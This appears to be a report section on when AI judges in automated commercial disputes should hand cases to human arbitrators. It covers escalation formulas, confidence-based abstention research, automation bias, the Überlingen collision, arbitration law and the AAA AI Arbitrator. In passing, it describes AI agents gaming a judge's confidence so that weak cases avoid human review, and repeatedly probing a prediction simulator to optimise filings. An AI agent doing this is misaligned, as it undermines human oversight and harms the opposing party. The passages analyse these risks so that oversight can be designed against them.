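
Suppose the AI judge is wrong 10% of the time, a human is wrong 4% of the time, and human review and delay cost $60. Sending a dispute to a human is then worthwhile only if more than $1,000 is at stake (60/0.06). In a $250 dispute, a human would prevent an expected loss of only $15.

| AI error rate | Human error rate | Cost of review and delay | Loss above which a human is worthwhile |
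|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | $60 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 4% | $60 | $6,000 |
| 40% | 15% | $60 | $240 |
| 10% | 4% | $10,500 | $175,000 |
| 3% | 4% | Any | None |

The third row could describe the hotel room in the wrong Portland, where the order was ambiguous and any judge might decide wrongly. At those rates, even a $250 dispute should go to a human. The fourth row assumes a full arbitration, with 21 hours of an arbitrator's time at $500 an hour. A cost of $60 pays for half an hour at $120 an hour, enough to read a short file but not to hear witnesses.

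Waiting for a human reviewer can cost more than the review. Holding $2,000 in escrow for another day costs about 55 cents at 10% annual interest. But if the dispute freezes files that ten engineers need, and their time is worth $100 an hour each, an eight-hour wait costs $8,000. That would raise the threshold for human review from $1,000 to about $134,000.

Stone's draft protocol also has a limit of $1,000, above which disputes go from AI panels to human arbitrators. The draft does not derive this limit from the formula above or any other, and it lists how to calibrate its limits as an open question. As a test, it proposes that the operator measure the share of transactions that lead to a dispute and adjust the fees if that share is above 5% or below 0.05%. But that share would not show whether AI panels make more mistakes than human arbitrators. The operator could find out by sending a random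 sample of small disputes to both.

The draft applies its limit to the value of the whole transaction. A dispute over the 800 descriptions in inches would go to humans because the order was worth $2,000, although only $160 is at stake. With the error rates above, human review would prevent an expected loss of $9.60. The draft also lets an order mark a requirement as needing human review, but it sends disputes over that requirement to its middle tier, where AI panels arbitrate.

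The formula also doesn't specify whose loss counts. If a wrong ruling takes $1,000 from the retailer and gives it to the translation firm, the two companies together have lost nothing, so a platform that counted only joint losses would almost never pay for a human. One reason to count the retailer's loss in full is that companies will avoid a platform that gives away their money by mistake. Another is that a seller that expects to win cases it should lose has less reason to do good work.

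### Escalating the cases where the AI is unsure

Some rulings are much more likely to be wrong than others, and an average error rate doesn't show which. If a platform can identify those rulings, it can send only them to a human.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. They tested it on judgments of which of two texts was better, and treated the majority view of human raters as the right answer. In their main experiment, it works as follows:

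1. The software puts each question to the judge model five times. Each prompt includes examples of a different person's past choices, so the five answers imitate five people.
2. It averages the five sets of probabilities. The average for the leading answer is the judge's confidence, which is low when the imitated people disagree.
3. It measures how often the judge disagreed with humans in 500 past cases, counting only those above a confidence threshold. It starts with a strict threshold and lowers it until it can no longer show that the disagreement rate is within the target.
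4. In new cases, it accepts rulings above the threshold. The rest go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and the software abstains if the strongest model is also unsure.

The third step accounts for chance in the sample of past cases. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence. If the judge disagreed with humans in 5 of 100 past cases above a threshold, its true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, so the threshold passes. With 6 disagreements, the true rate could plausibly exceed 10%, so the threshold fails.

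With a target of 90% agreement, the software judged 55.7% of comparisons between summaries of online posts. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, each with a different random split of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to judge every case. It met the target in only 47.5% of runs when the threshold was set from the observed disagreement rate, with no allowance for chance. Newer models would probably need to abstain less often.

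The paper's software escalates cases only to other models and leaves the remaining 44.3% undecided. Sending those cases to humans might help less than it seems, because humans may also disagree about them more often. In a separate test on chatbot answers, Jung and colleagues found that an average of 90.2% of human raters agreed with the majority in the cases the software judged, compared with 81.5% in those where it abstained. Disagreement with the majority was therefore almost twice as common in the abstained cases.

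The formula depends on the difference between the AI's error rate and the human's. If a case is as hard for a human as for the AI, escalating it adds cost without improving the ruling. A platform should therefore have humans independently decide a sample of the uncertain cases, and compare their error rate with the AI's.

The guarantee relies on the judge being right more often when it is more confident. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that this is not always true, even with GPT-4 as the judge. They trained a separate program to estimate confidence, and it met the target agreement levels more often. Either way, the guarantee covers the average accepted case, not each ruling. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), a paper on a similar method, warns against treating such guarantees as certificates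 of correctness and still recommends human oversight when the stakes are high.

New disputes must also resemble the past ones used for calibration. Jung and colleagues found that their method still worked when the answers came from models absent from the calibration data, but those models were not trying to influence the judge. An agent that learned which kinds of submission make a judge confident could use them to keep a weak case from reaching a human.

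Sometimes the judge lacks a fact that software could look up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a system that searches the web when the judge is unsure and then has it judge again. If the judge is still unsure, the system flags the case for human review, a stage the researchers did not build. With a 20% limit on errors, one model could judge about 45% of answers to trivia questions without a search. In the translation dispute, the equivalent would be to request the server's record of the upload before asking a human to choose between the companies' logs.

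### Cases that error rates do not settle

An error rate is meaningful only if there is a right answer. Four common arguments for sending a dispute to a human concern cases where there may not be one, or where the loss is hard to measure.

When the rule itself is in question, one ruling can affect many later cases, especially where arbitrators have to take earlier rulings into account, as in Stone's draft. If 1,000 later orders leave out the state in the same way, a ruling on one $250 room could influence $250,000 of transactions. That justifies a human hearing for the first case, but once a human has settled the rule, an AI judge can apply it to the later ones.

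Human discretion also has a drawback: the federal judges in the car accident experiment chose the legally correct state only about half the time. A platform should therefore ask a human what an unclear rule means, but not reopen a clear rule whenever a party dislikes the result. Even when a rule is unclear, an arbitrator may be the wrong person to ask. If a term in a marketplace's contract is vague, the companies that use the marketplace should approve new wording.

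A dispute over values should go to whoever has the authority to rank them. For example, a utility's managers should decide how much money it gives up for an hour of battery reserve, because an outside arbitrator has no better claim to make that decision than a program does. Rather than decide every evening, the managers can set a price for reserve once, let the programs apply it, and take back the decision if conditions fall outside the range they considered.

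A wrong ruling is worse when the harm is irreversible, because an appeal cannot repair it. If an agent wants to delete the only copy of a disputed dataset, locking the data until a human rules does little harm. Where software can undo a ruling, it can rule at once and let a human check later. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes independent adjudication before any irreversible action. But this is a working paper from an organisation that promotes its own crypto token, and the paper's main example is hypothetical.

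Waiting for a ruling can also cause irreversible harm, as when a refrigerated delivery spoils while two agents dispute who gets the loading dock. The argument for sending a dispute to a human is therefore strongest when pausing is safe, as it is with the dataset. Otherwise, a human has to choose the emergency rule in advance.

Third parties need protection because they have not agreed to the procedure and may not know about it. Suppose two network operators' agents dispute a gain of $200 and settle by raising transmission power, which costs nearby users $5,000 in lost service. Both operators are satisfied, so neither will ask for a human, and the platform would have to send the dispute to one automatically whenever a settlement affects outsiders beyond a set limit. But an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' consent, so the users might need a regulator or a court instead.

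### How many humans it takes

A large platform would need many human reviewers even if it escalated few disputes. If it handled 100,000 disputes a day and escalated 5% of them, humans would have to decide 5,000 cases a day. At 30 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work, or about 313 people working eight hours. At $60 per case, the reviews would cost $300,000 a day.

| Share escalated | Cases for humans each day | People needed each day |
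|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 63 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 313 |
| 44.3% | 44,300 | 2,769 |

The last row uses the share that Jung and colleagues' software left undecided in the summary test. None of the rows allows for breaks, training or days off. If each person worked five days a week on a platform that never closed, the 5% rate would require about 438 people.

The workload also varies from day to day. If the escalation rate rose from 5% to 6%, 313 people would fall behind by almost 1,000 cases a day. A faulty update to a popular buying agent could cause such a rise overnight, before the platform could hire anyone. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a danger of systems with many agents.

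When there are too few reviewers, the formula can help decide which cases they see. The expected benefit of a human ruling is (a − h)L − c. After the $60 cost, a ruling has an expected benefit of $120 in a $3,000 dispute with a 6-point difference in error rates, and $180 in an $800 dispute with a 30-point difference. The smaller dispute should go first if both take the same time.

A queue for human review also gives some parties a reason to escalate. A company that owes money can gain from delay, so it may make an easy case look difficult. Charging the losing side for an unnecessary escalation would discourage this. The remaining cases need a default while they wait, such as letting the AI ruling stand provisionally or keeping the money in escrow.

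### Speed and conflicting authority

Some conflicts end before a human can understand them, and a human who intervenes late can make matters worse. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals and assign one crew to climb and the other to descend. In this report's terms, this is automated adjudication of a dispute over airspace.

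Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last minute in its report of May 2004.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 seconds | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew again to descend |
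| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide while both are descending |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level.

The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled some of his equipment. The investigators found that he noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew acted against the TCAS advice. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid.

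In October 2002, before finishing their report, the investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow the system's advice even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers may not try to change an aircraft's path once its crew has reported a manoeuvre in response to TCAS.

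The new rule gives the software priority for a short period in which humans lack the time and information to do better. Before and after that period, the controller is in charge. Agents that control physical equipment need a similar rule. For example, a power grid operator might be able to change its programs' goals at any time but not override an emergency disconnection until it is complete.

Commercial disputes usually allow more time, but they can still produce conflicting rulings. An AI panel could order a refund while a human arbitrator, working from a separate complaint, orders payment to the seller. Under Stone's draft, the ruling with the latest valid signature prevails, which works as long as the money is still in escrow. A safer design would stop the AI panel from ruling once a human takes the case, and would show all parties who is in charge.

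### Reviewers who approve too readily

The escalation formula assumes that a human arbiter reaches an independent view. Many systems instead show the reviewer the AI's draft, and people often accept an automated recommendation they would otherwise have rejected, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated suggestions, in a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The researchers showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the ratings wrong on purpose.

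| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced mammogram readers did better, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Weighing a contract is a different task, and an arbitrator may have more time, but both tasks require an expert to reject a plausible answer already on the screen.

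People can also overlook problems that software fails to flag. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students who had an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without the aid responded to 97% of the same events. A reviewer who sees only the cases an AI judge flags as uncertain has even less chance of finding the mistakes it made with high confidence, so a platform also needs to send reviewers some unflagged cases.

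Familiarity with AI may not solve the problem. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that surveyed arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. The survey does not show whether regular users had learned how reliable AI is, had stopped checking it, or used it more because they already trusted it.

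Automation bias can raise the escalation threshold by making human review less effective. Suppose reviewers catch only a fifth of the AI judge's mistakes and introduce none of their own. The error rate falls from 10% to 8%, rather than to the 4% expected from an independent human. If the review still costs $60, the threshold rises from $1,000 to $3,000. A three-minute check that caught the same mistakes for $6 would be worthwhile above $300. Quick approval can therefore have some value, as long as nobody mistakes it for a full human ruling.

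A platform can measure how often human reviewers catch mistakes in the AI's draft rulings by giving them some drafts that it knows are wrong. If they correct 10 of 50, they are catching about a fifth of the mistakes. The platform can also ask reviewers to record a provisional ruling before they see the AI's draft. That takes longer, so it suits high-value cases better than small ones.

### What the law requires in late 2026

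Some countries, including France, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, allow only natural persons (human beings) to serve as arbitrators. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, for example, provides that only a natural person may carry out an arbitrator's task. The article is part of the code's rules on domestic arbitration, and the code does not expressly extend it to international cases. But *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, argues that the article would support a challenge if an arbitrator signed an award that an AI had decided.

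The US Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require a human arbitrator. It may therefore allow the AI panels in Stone's draft, but a court might still refuse to enforce their rulings. Where the law does require a human arbitrator, companies might still agree by contract to accept a program's decision. If the loser then refused to pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the faster procedure for enforcing an arbitration award.

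The European Union's AI Act allows AI in dispute resolution but classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk, but the Act's preamble limits this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. A tool that only carries out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files, can be exempt. Software that only follows rules written by people can also be exempt, because the preamble does not count it as AI.

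Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to override the system and be aware of automation bias. The preamble says AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides how courts read a law but does not create a separate ban.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system. A platform that serves European companies therefore has about a year to prepare. Until then, national arbitration laws are the more immediate limit.

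Courts have also begun to examine how human arbitrators use AI. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a dispute over 1,225,000 Canadian dollars that a health authority allegedly owed a clinic. The arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the clinic missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal authority cited in the award was invented, including three court decisions and a scholarly article. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

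The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, told *Global Arbitration Review* that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check. The court nevertheless concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision. It did not require expert evidence that he had used AI, because the ordinary civil standard of proof applied and signs such as invented authorities can be enough to meet it. The breach was serious enough to annul the award because those authorities were central to its reasoning. The court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days.

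The court did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. It compared AI tools with law clerks, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning, and said that minor use might not invalidate an award. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* likewise notes that the award was not annulled simply because AI was used. Law360 raises the harder problem of detecting excessive reliance when the citations are real. As newer tools invent fewer authorities, an arbitrator could adopt an AI's reasoning in full and leave no obvious trace.

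Under English law, a party must show that a serious irregularity caused substantial injustice. An invented citation may not be enough if the result would have been the same without it. A party can also lose its right to object if it could have discovered the problem earlier with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown warns that a party may lose this right by failing to check its opponent's citations, since looking one up takes minutes. This would not apply if the false citation first appeared in the award, because the parties could not have objected earlier.

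### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The best-known system that combines an AI draft with a human decision is the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. It serves people and companies, not AI agents, and covers only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents. Both parties must agree to use it.

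The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each party checks that the summary of its submissions is correct.
2. The AI prepares an account of the case, a timeline and a list of the main issues. The parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
3. The arbitrator edits the AI's summary of the issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them.
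4. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the American Arbitration Association trained the tool on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases and then calibrated it with human input. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association considers the tool suitable for straightforward contract disputes but "not suitable" for those with live witnesses or complex factual issues. In May 2026, Dechert expected the association to add other kinds of dispute later in the year. As of 17 August, the association's *AI in Dispute Resolution* still listed only construction.

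The association reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Faegre Drinker attributes these figures to early testing. They do not show whether the awards are as accurate as those from ordinary arbitration. Parties that choose the tool may also have simpler cases, which would make it look faster and cheaper than it is.

The association says a human always decides the outcome, but the arbitrator reads the AI's analysis before ruling, which can cause automation bias. The parties see neither that analysis nor the draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. The association could provide better evidence by publishing how often arbitrators reverse the draft's outcome and how often they correct drafts that contain deliberate mistakes. A low reversal rate alone could mean either that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators approved them too readily.

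In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, one supporter of the tool calls it a necessary experiment but admits not knowing whether AI can yet decide any type of arbitral dispute.

The association has also announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI to predict how an arbitrator might view a case. It could encourage settlement by showing an overconfident company the weaknesses in its position. But Dechert suggests that parties use it to test their submissions, and an AI agent could do so hundreds of times if the price and the rules allowed. The company could then file the version that the AI rated highest, and the human arbitrator would receive a draft award based on that version.
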